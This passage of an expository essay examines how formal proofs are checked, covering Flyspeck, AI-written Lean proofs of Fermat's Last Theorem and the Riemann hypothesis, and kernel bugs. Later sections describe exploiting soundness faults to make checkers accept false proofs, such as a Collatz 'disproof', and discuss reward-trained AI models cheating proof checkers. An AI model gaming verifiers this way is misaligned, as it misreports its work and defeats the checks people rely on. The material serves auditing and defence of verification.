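Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y's and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1, and the system has no solution. In a large system, finding multipliers that work takes specialized software, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The team used ordinary, unverified programs to find the multipliers, which was safe because wrong ones would not have produced a contradiction. HOL Light then did the arithmetic for all the systems in about 15 hours.

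The nonlinear inequalities have no such short certificates. There are nearly a thousand of them, and most require proving that a function of up to six variables stays below zero over a range of values. A computer can prove this with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive whenever x lies between 1 and 2. On that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. This doesn't prove the claim, because the range includes negative numbers. A better method starts from the value at the midpoint, about 0.517, and uses the derivatives to limit how far the function can move away from it. The range shrinks to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the claim. If the range this method gives is still too wide, the program divides the values of the variables into smaller boxes and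 treats each separately.

Alexey Solovyev, who formalized this part, ended up with more than 23,000 inequalities to check. An ordinary program does the calculation in about 10 hours. HOL Light took about 5,000 processor-hours, even though an unverified program had already worked out where to cut. HOL Light is slower because it proves the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's arithmetic. Solovyev had already sped it up a great deal, for instance by proving large addition and multiplication tables in advance so that HOL Light could look up results.

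### Producing, refereeing, formalizing, rechecking

Hales estimates that the formal proof runs to about half a million lines and took 20 work-years, as he had predicted in 2003. That is roughly 100 lines per working day. The original proof probably took less than half as much work. Hales put all his efforts into the problem from January 1994, and Ferguson joined him later, so the two must have spent less than ten work-years on it by August 1998, not counting Hales's earlier experiments.

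| Task | Human work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the original proof, 1994–1998 | under 10 work-years | a proof with at least one real mistake |
| Refereeing it | twelve referees, about five years | "99% certain" |
| Revising and formalizing it, 2003–2014 | about 20 work-years | about 500,000 lines |
| Rechecking the formal proof | little beyond setting up the computers | acceptance after about 5,000 processor-hours |

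Someone who already has the files can check the proof with very little work compared with producing it. The 5,000 processor-hours took less than a week on 32 cores. Radboud University repeated the nonlinear part on other machines in October 2014, in six days, and got identical results. But the referees had no such files. Even if each of the twelve had given two full months a year for five years, refereeing would have taken ten work-years, half of what Flyspeck took. Measured by effort, Flyspeck is an example of easy checking only if its 20 work-years count as part of producing the proof rather than judging it.

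Some of the twenty work-years went into revising the mathematics rather than translating it. Hales recalls asking himself each week whether revising the mathematics or formalizing it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end the answer was always revision. The project also led to large additions to HOL Light's libraries for geometry and analysis, which other people can use. Much of the remaining time went to tedious work, such as looking up the names of lemmas, most of which a formal proof has to cite by name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches for these names. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes such transcription by hand as a thing of the past, now that AI systems can translate papers into formal proofs.

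### Where the parts join

No single run of HOL Light ends with the Kepler conjecture. What it proves is a conditional statement:

```
|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The symbol `/\` means "and". The proof of this theorem covers the text and the linear programs, while the nonlinear inequalities and the list of graphs remain as assumptions.

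About 600 separate sessions of HOL Light, running in parallel, proved the nonlinear inequalities. In the LCF design a theorem exists only inside the running program, so it cannot be transferred directly between sessions. The team therefore modified HOL Light to save a fingerprint of each theorem a session proves. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the statement and from every definition, type and axiom on which the statement rests. Another session accepts the same statement without proof if it computes a matching fingerprint. The team used this version only to assemble the inequalities, but anyone who believes the final result has to trust it.

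The list of graphs was harder to transfer to HOL Light, because Isabelle's proof runs a program and takes the output as a theorem, which HOL Light's kernel does not permit. So the team copied the theorem's statement and all its definitions into HOL Light by hand, without the proof. Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

Suppose somebody had copied one condition in the definition of "tame" into HOL Light slightly too loosely. The HOL Light definition would then include some graphs that the Isabelle definition excludes, and those graphs could be missing from the archive. The combined proof would miss a counterexample with such a missing graph, even though each system had correctly proved its own theorem. An odd definition would do no harm as long as both systems shared it, because a separate proof in HOL Light shows that every counterexample yields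 a graph satisfying it. The shared definition of a plane graph is in fact very odd. It covers the graphs that a drawing procedure from Hales's old program can produce, and Hales found it very unpleasant to prove that it captures planarity in the sense he needed.

Hales and colleagues reply that the copying involved no mathematical reasoning and that both systems generated the archive from the same file. They also argue that the theorem concerns only finitely many cases, so one could in principle write it out in plain propositional logic, where the two systems cannot disagree. That answers the worry about different logics but does not rule out a copying error. A reader also has to trust Isabelle, including its mechanism for running programs. Adams points out that Isabelle had a logical inconsistency in its handling of overloaded definitions (several definitions under one name), which its developers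 corrected in 2014. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach's *A mechanised semantics for HOL with ad-hoc overloading* has since given a machine-checked proof that a logic with this feature is consistent.

Checking the list inside HOL Light would remove the weak link. In 2018, Wiedijk and John Harrison, the author of HOL Light, made a more automated translation of the definitions. Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could do the whole calculation in about 3,000 hours. This work was still unfinished when Hales wrote his retrospective.

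### Reading the statement

A formal proof still leaves people with Pollack's question of whether the theorem is the right one. Here the statement is short. It says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

$$\operatorname{card}(V \cap B(0,r)) \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

V is the set of the balls' centers, and "packing" means any two different centers are at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 do not overlap. The left side counts the centers inside a large sphere of radius r.

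A reader has to see that this is Kepler's claim about density. The large sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the count divided by r³ is roughly the fraction of the sphere the balls fill. Dividing both sides by r³ bounds this fraction by π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the sphere grows. The bound needs a term like this because a sphere of radius 1 can coincide with a ball and be completely full.

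The team chose this form because it does not mention volume, so the reader does not have to check a formal definition of volume. They also proved a list of familiar facts about the remaining definitions. For π, they proved that the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … approach a quarter of the formally defined number, with an explicit bound on the error. A reader needs some undergraduate mathematics and perhaps an hour to judge this, but does not need to know how the proof works. On the capability reading, Flyspeck does as well as the four color theorem.

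### Replaying the proof in another system

Adams, who had worked on Flyspeck, thought that finished formal proofs were getting too little scrutiny. He argued that an auditor should assume malice, because a contributor paid by the lemma might cheat, and the improbability of an innocent mistake doesn't rule that out. HOL Light is particularly vulnerable because its proof scripts are OCaml programs, and OCaml has features that let a program bypass the protected data type on which the LCF design depends. Adams printed a trigonometric lemma from Flyspeck with an exponent changed from 2 to 4, which made it false. HOL Light had accepted it because of a small addition to the script that few people would notice among half a million lines. He challenged his readers to find the trick.

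His remedy is to check a record of the proof's basic steps instead of the scripts. An adapted version of HOL Light records each step as it runs, and a different program replays them. This gives HOL Light the kind of certificate that de Bruijn wanted. Adams replayed the main text in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had written for checking other systems' proofs. There is a $100 reward for anyone who finds a flaw in it. Recording took about 7 hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files. HOL Zero replayed them in 6 hours, and a stripped-down HOL Light in about half an hour. Both produced the same final theorem, and the proof added no axioms to HOL Zero.

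Hales and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", which claims too much. Adams replayed only the text part, took the results of all three calculations as assumptions, and did not review the content of those assumptions. He called his audit partial, and not independent because he had taken part in the project. He estimated that a full audit would need a reworked version of the Isabelle part and perhaps a month of computing.

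A second program also adds less assurance if it shares components with the first. Chow (2025) asked how to do the same for Lean in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a discussion among Lean users named after an earlier paper by Adams. He observed that an auditor would be tempted to use the same library for large-number arithmetic as the original proof, so a bug in that library could affect both the proof and the audit.

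### When the screen shows a different theorem

Even a careful reader of the final statement sees only what the proof assistant prints. The kernel works on an internal data structure, which a separate part of the program turns into text. In *Pollack-inconsistency*, Wiedijk (2012) showed that this text can mislead, and named the problem after Pollack. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can "correctly parse formulas that it printed itself" (as quoted by Ken Kubota). HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar all fail this test in some cases.

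If a system allows spaces and logical symbols in variable names, a trivial theorem can look on screen like a different and false statement. HOL Light also leaves out types when it prints, so a theorem that holds only for a type with a single element can appear to hold for every type. The kernel has made no mistake in either case, and a second kernel would accept the same proof. Wiedijk's test does not catch every fault of this kind, since a system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" back as "true" would pass.

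Hardly anyone would choose such names by accident, although Adams warns that a badly written automatic routine might generate them. He designed HOL Zero to print formulas unambiguously, so when it displayed the same final theorem as HOL Light, this was evidence that HOL Light had displayed the theorem correctly as well as that the proof was valid.

Paulson proposed a different safeguard in a 2016 mailing-list discussion with Makarius, Pollack and other developers. He argued that people should write formal proofs that a mathematician can follow without a computer, so that belief in them need not depend on the machine alone. Adams replied that this would not help with much of Flyspeck, where long automated steps prove the linear and nonlinear inequalities.

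## Fermat's Last Theorem: checking 13 million lines written by AI

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It took eleven days, compared with eleven years for Flyspeck. People contributed one line of Lean, which states the theorem, and a few remarks about priorities. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project to formalize the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he noted that it was the last theorem left to formalize on a list of 100 that Wiedijk had set as a challenge some twenty years before.

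Number theorists already believed the theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair, with Richard Taylor's help. Buzzard puts the chance that the published proof is correct at 99.9 percent, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, so a formal version could add little to his confidence. The formal version was the largest Lean proof anyone had built, at about 13 million lines, and an AI had written nearly all of it. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year.

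### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's first attempts failed. It used teams of agents, copies of the model that each work independently on part of a task. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, adds that they duplicated work. The effort succeeded after the company moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final lines, excluding boilerplate.

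Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. An agent working on a hard statement can post several easier ones and prove the hard one from them. Other agents then prove the easier statements or break them down further. Each proof depends only on the statements directly below it, so dozens of agents can work at once and Lean can compile each proof separately. Every statement also has a plain English description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

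The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p, it would give an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) with very odd properties. Wiles's argument shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then turns this form into another of a type so simple that none exist. Buzzard's own project follows a more modern route.

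According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents started in the early hours of August 7 and had proved more than 10,000 theorems by the sixth day. Peng occasionally told them what to work on, for example by writing "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents' forecasts were often far off. One agent expected a step to take weeks, and another reported finishing it in two hours and sixteen minutes. At ten in the evening on August 17, they proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The agents had written about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

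### False statements that could do no harm

The agents wrote the intermediate statements as well as the proofs, and some of the statements were false. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it, and proved the whole branch that depended on it within three hours. On the last day, a false lemma passed its first review, but a different agent caught it by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms.

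An hour and a half before the end, an agent rechecked a lemma it had approved, because another agent had objected. It had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by a number r gives the same result. This is false for angles, for example. 10° and 190° are different angles, but doubling either gives 20°, since 380° is a full turn plus 20°. The agent found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

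These reviews saved the agents a lot of wasted effort, but the final theorem did not depend on them. If every reviewer had missed a false lemma, no agent could have found a proof of it that a correct kernel accepts, so the lemma and every theorem that depended on it would have stayed unproved. A badly chosen definition is just as harmless if it stays out of the final statement, as Gonthier's hypermaps did. Anthropic warns that the results labeled "Ribet" and "Wiles" in its files are restricted versions, and that nobody should cite them as the general theorems. The labels could mislead someone who wants a formal proof of Ribet's theorem, but they don't affect the proof of Fermat's.

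Nobody therefore has to trust the agents or read what they wrote. The agents misremembered textbook facts and approved false lemmas, and according to the project's own documentation, no one has refereed the result as mathematics. The proof is still correct, and someone who couldn't follow a page of it can know that. This is the strongest example for the capability reading because the gap between the proof's author and its judge is so wide. Besides knowing that the kernel accepts the proof, the judge needs to be sure that the pieces form a single proof and that the statement at the top is the right one.

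### From 29,511 checks to one proof

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, Lean had not yet checked a proof of it from beginning to end. The platform compiles each proof against the statements it uses and assumes those statements are true. If the proof of A used B and the proof of B used A, both would pass even though neither had been proved. One agent explained this gap to the people following the project that evening and recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

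The next morning the team recompiled every proof outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project. Lean does not allow files to import each other in a circle, so this build excludes circular proofs. It also fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly three axioms, the same three that Mathlib uses:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
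- `Quot.sound` lets one treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.

Without a limit on axioms, a prover could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and finish in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. A file that contains `sorry` compiles with only a warning, but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, so the same test detects it.

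### One line that people have to read

Buzzard shows how a short statement can go wrong in a later post on Xena, *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026). With the exponent moved to the front, his version of the theorem is:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition without complaint. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. So is a = 0 with b and c equal to any number at all. The statement needs to say that the numbers are positive:

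```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the fault in the first version. Even if everyone missed it, the mistake would come to light, because no one can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone had typed `a < 0` for `a > 0`, no natural number would meet the condition, so the statement would be true for that reason alone, and the kernel would accept a proof a few words long. Only a person reading the statement can catch this, though for Fermat that takes a minute and little more than school mathematics.

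### How comparator matches the statements

The reader also has to know that the line on the screen is the one the other 13 million lines prove. The comparator tool verifies this. Developers at the Lean Focused Research Organization, which maintains Lean, built it for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs, so they designed it to handle untrusted provers. Lean's *Comparator* describes how it works.

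The recipient writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. The prover supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles both files inside a sandbox, which keeps a malicious file from altering anything else on the computer, and exports the results as plain data.
2. It compares the two statements and every definition on which they rest, all the way down to the natural numbers. If the prover has changed any of these definitions, the comparison fails.
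3. It goes through the proof and confirms that it uses only axioms on the recipient's list, normally the three above.
4. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient wishes, through an independent checker called nanoda.

The challenge file for Fermat's Last Theorem imported only Mathlib. Comparator confirmed the match, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. Anthropic's build also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from the one the agents proved. This is useful because people wrote and reviewed Mathlib's version before the agents began.

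The guarantee holds only if the recipient controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the prover's files on the same machine, since compiling them could have changed the challenge. The sandbox and at least one of the kernels must also work.

Comparator also cannot check whether an answer is what the recipient had in mind. Suppose the challenge is to settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in a blank with "true" or "false" and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to what is in the blank. A prover can pass every automatic test by writing "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and proving that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for any challenge that leaves a definition open.

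### The judge's computer

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, he put the files in a sandbox on his own machine and tried to compile them, but quickly ran out of memory. As he recounts in the same Xena post, he told Anthropic that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. The Next Web reports that this took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib. Buzzard also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines, which he found only defined a convenience tactic.

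Anthropic reports that a clean build took 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 processor-hours. That is roughly a ninth of what HOL Light needed for the nonlinear inequalities in Flyspeck. The Fermat proof is far longer, but it is mostly argument, whereas Flyspeck's inequalities were calculation. Buzzard's main obstacle was memory, not processor time, and the company whose work he was judging supplied the memory he lacked. That arrangement works when the two sides trust each other, but a judge who suspected the prover would want their own machine.

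Maintaining the proof also takes effort. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

Larger projects will make checking harder. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, counts 2.5 million lines in Mathlib and more than 50 million in a formal proof of the Courtade–Kumar theorem, and mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of rechecking proofs with external checkers does not scale to such sizes, because Lean has to write the entire proof to a text file and the checker has to start from the beginning each time. He wants a compact binary format and checkers that process only what has changed.

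### The falling cost of formalization

Flyspeck took a lot of work to check, mainly because people had to write the formal proof first. Writing formal proofs was still slow in 2025. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says he spent most of that year working with at least five collaborators to define a certain space of automorphic forms and show that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known the result since the 1960s.

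AI systems took over much of this work within a year. Hales starts his list of milestones in autoformalization, the AI translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, in September 2025. That month the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI that needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that two weeks of work had produced 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook. In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest way to pack balls in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case. The proof was initially about 500,000 lines long, the same length as Flyspeck, and was later pruned to 200,000. A group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks in May, and the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in August.

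The Flyspeck team wrote about 100 lines per person per working day. Urban's project averaged more than 9,000 lines a day, and the Fermat agents more than a million. Line counts are a crude measure, especially since the Fermat agents repeated themselves. About a fifth of the lines in their proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the tree, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Even so, formalizing proofs now takes far less work.

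The Next Web estimates that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable Claude model. The estimate covers only what the agents wrote in the successful run, and Anthropic's actual cost is not public. Buzzard's five-year grant was £1 million. Smaller theorems cost much less to formalize. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

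This strengthens the cost reading where Flyspeck left it weakest, on the labor of formalization. A journal that receives an ordinary paper no longer has to choose between a referee and twenty years of labor, because an AI can write the formal version. The journal needs to trust that AI no more than it trusts the paper. Buzzard expects such tools to find errors in the existing literature and reduce referees' work. For a theorem as deep as Fermat's, $300,000 is still far more than a journal spends on refereeing, but a machine check may soon cost less than refereeing for a paper that builds on mathematics already in a library.

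Extending Mathlib itself takes no less work than before. People review every addition, to keep the library usable and because other statements will depend on its definitions. As of mid-2026, more than 2,600 proposed additions were waiting, and Mathlib's maintainers ask contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. The Fermat files, which have no comments and use machine-made names, would fail most of the library's entry rules.

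### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

The Fermat agents were translating a proof that experts had studied for thirty years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude and that nobody had yet studied. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper to referee, only a four-page note and the Lean source.

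The statement, however, was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on it long before, together with a formal proof of a classical theorem about primes that uses the same definitions. Slightly rearranged, but with the same meaning, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
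```

The statement concerns every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The condition on the second line excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, using `n + 1` because ℕ starts at 0. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes a point where the zeta function is undefined but Lean's version, like its `deriv`, still returns a value. The hypothesis is that every remaining zero has real part 1/2. Reading this statement takes more mathematics than reading Fermat's, because the reader also has to inspect the definition of `riemannZeta`. But experts had inspected that definition before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his.

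Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem used only the three standard axioms. The exported proof filled 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older copy of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one of the types in the proof, so its result is not evidence against the proof. Sutherland's instructions for repeating the check specify about 100 gigabytes of memory. At the same ratio of file size to code, a library of a billion lines would fill 3.6 terabytes, which helps explain de Moura's concern.

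Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped with both the proof and this test of it, which makes other people's results more important. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same export. Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both confirmed that the theorem was the one stated in Mathlib. The two communities declared full confidence in the proof about a day after its release, whereas the referees of Hales's Kepler proof did not reach full confidence in five years.

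De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that Alpöge's files meet neither requirement. They do not argue that a step is wrong, so one can accept their definition of "proof" without doubting the Riemann hypothesis. They are right that the kernel's check did not provide understanding. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in their statement that they look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas.

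## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: faults in the checkers

The Lean and Mathlib communities trusted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because several checkers had accepted it. Four months earlier, in July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda had both accepted an incorrect proof.

The Collatz conjecture had been open for nearly a century. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on verified proof assistants for more than a decade, published Lean files with a complete "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI.

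### Two unrelated faults

The disproof required no discovery about Collatz sequences. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of the proposition `False`. Anyone who gets a kernel to accept one can then prove anything, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to how Lean's kernel handles some inductive types. Users define such a type by listing the ways to build its members. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Some definitions are nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one, and the conversion sometimes dropped a part before the kernel had checked it.

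Lean's elaborator does check that part, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault. Kumar's files used metaprogramming to run a program inside Lean that passed a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug because Lean's logic forbids the step, but the kernel failed to enforce that rule.

Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated fault. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a fix had come out about a week before Lean's fault became known. Kumar's proof passed both programs because the old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both faults came to light in the same month because AI models had become strong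 enough to find them.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the fault could be exploited even in proofs checked with comparator, which relies on the kernels to check the proof itself. The notes advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

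The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a verified proof assistant he helped write. According to the post, everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, found the cheat.

### A summer of bug hunting

AI had already begun to find faults in kernels. In March, people working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his files, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes (2026) play down the bug because exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator.

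After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 describe another three ways to prove `False`, which he reported later in August.

One fault was in how the kernel reused its earlier comparisons. It combined their results in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this fault to build false proofs, which Nanoda rejected. Another fault was in the test of whether an expression is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, the kernel treated the result as "no" instead of stopping, and so skipped a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that used this fault, so running both programs, as Lean's developers recommend, would not have helped. The third fault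 was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for programs written in Lean, and did not affect kernels built without it.

The trusted base also has weak points outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean's editor putting check marks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The company's researchers found the cause, a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text, while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers have since stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could in rare cases make Lean accept something false. Chow had worried about a shared library of this kind when he asked how to audit large Lean proofs.

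### Reliable for honest proofs

The three August faults all required deliberately constructed input, so they don't show that mathematicians had been relying on false theorems. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean's checkers over many years. The August faults matter to people who receive proofs from an untrusted source, but hardly at all to people who check their own work.

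The claim that checking is easy therefore needs qualifying when it is taken to mean that checking is reliable. A kernel's record on proofs that people wrote in good faith shows how often accidental mistakes slip through, but not whether some file exists that the kernel would wrongly accept. A producer who searches for such a file needs to find only one. In July 2026, Lean's kernel had an extremely good record on good-faith proofs, but such a file existed.

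The usual remedy is to run more than one checker. How much a second one helps depends on how often it fails on the same proofs as the first:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{first accepts}) \times P(\text{second accepts, given that the first did})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two checkers accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, the second also accepts one in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that get past the first, so both accept only one in a million. If they share some faults, so that the second accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that get past the first, both accept one in 10,000. If the second is a copy of the first, both accept one in 1,000, the same as the first alone.

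| Checkers | One invalid proof passes | At least one of 10,000 invalid proofs passes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| Two with some faults in common | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Two with independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the 10,000 attempts are independent. It shows why a persistent producer is more dangerous than a careless one, since an AI system can easily make 10,000 attempts. Real searches can also do much better than chance, because the checkers' source code is public. Kumar's proof, for example, relied on two unrelated faults, which an accidental error would almost never have hit together. But once somebody has found a fault in each checker and built a file that exploits both, the chance that the second checker accepts what the first accepted is close to 1. Against such a producer, a second checker mainly adds the work of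 finding another fault and building a single file that exploits both.

Checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the package page for Carneiro's checker lean4lean, states that the checker derives directly from Lean's official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, and it did share the Collatz bug. Nanoda is a separate program in another language, but it shared one August fault with the official kernel. External checkers also read the same exported files and may accept some facts in them without checking. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "kiota"* describes a newer checker that works out some of these facts itself and takes about 37 minutes to check Mathlib.

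Nobody yet knows whether AI systems will cheat in this way without being told to. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Max, who works on formal methods and security, expects this to happen because companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards tend to find ways to cheat.

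Thomas, who programs Lean's internals for a living, expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts will quickly spot any exploit. An exploit has to reach the checker as a plain data file, which people can examine in many ways without running the cheat's code. For instance, Lean reports an error if someone writes out Kumar's faulty definition as ordinary source code. This argument is convincing for a small file, or for a result as startling as a disproof of Collatz. But a small exploit is much harder to find in tens of millions of lines, and people check less carefully when a proof confirms what they already believed.

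In his post on Xena, Buzzard says he thinks it is as much an oversimplification to believe that Lean's acceptance of a proof means little as to believe that it settles the matter. The argument that it means little is that Lean has had one soundness bug and may well have more, and that AI systems exploit whatever earns them a reward. The record supports Buzzard, since every fault that became public took deliberate construction to exploit, and the developers repaired each one. A recipient with current versions of several checkers is therefore much better protected than Kumar's first readers were.

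### How much belongs in the kernel

Five days after Kumar published his files, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed the design of Lean, arguing that systems like Lean and Rocq put far too much in their kernels. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, and several earlier soundness bugs in Rocq came from its kernel's handling of recursive functions. Paulson wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

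The kernels of Isabelle and HOL Light have no rules for inductive types. Other parts of each system construct these types from a few basic principles. To define the natural numbers, for example, one can start with an infinite collection, choose an element as zero and a function as "successor", and take the smallest set that contains zero and the successor of each of its members. This set contains only zero, its successor, the successor of that, and so on. The proof assistant then has to prove, using the ordinary rules of logic, that induction works for this set. If the construction contains a mistake, the proof fails, but no false theorem can result.

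Lean's kernel instead accepts any definition by listing that passes certain tests, and generates the rule of induction itself. An error in those tests can let in a contradiction. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil", though he admits that the toil is gruelling.

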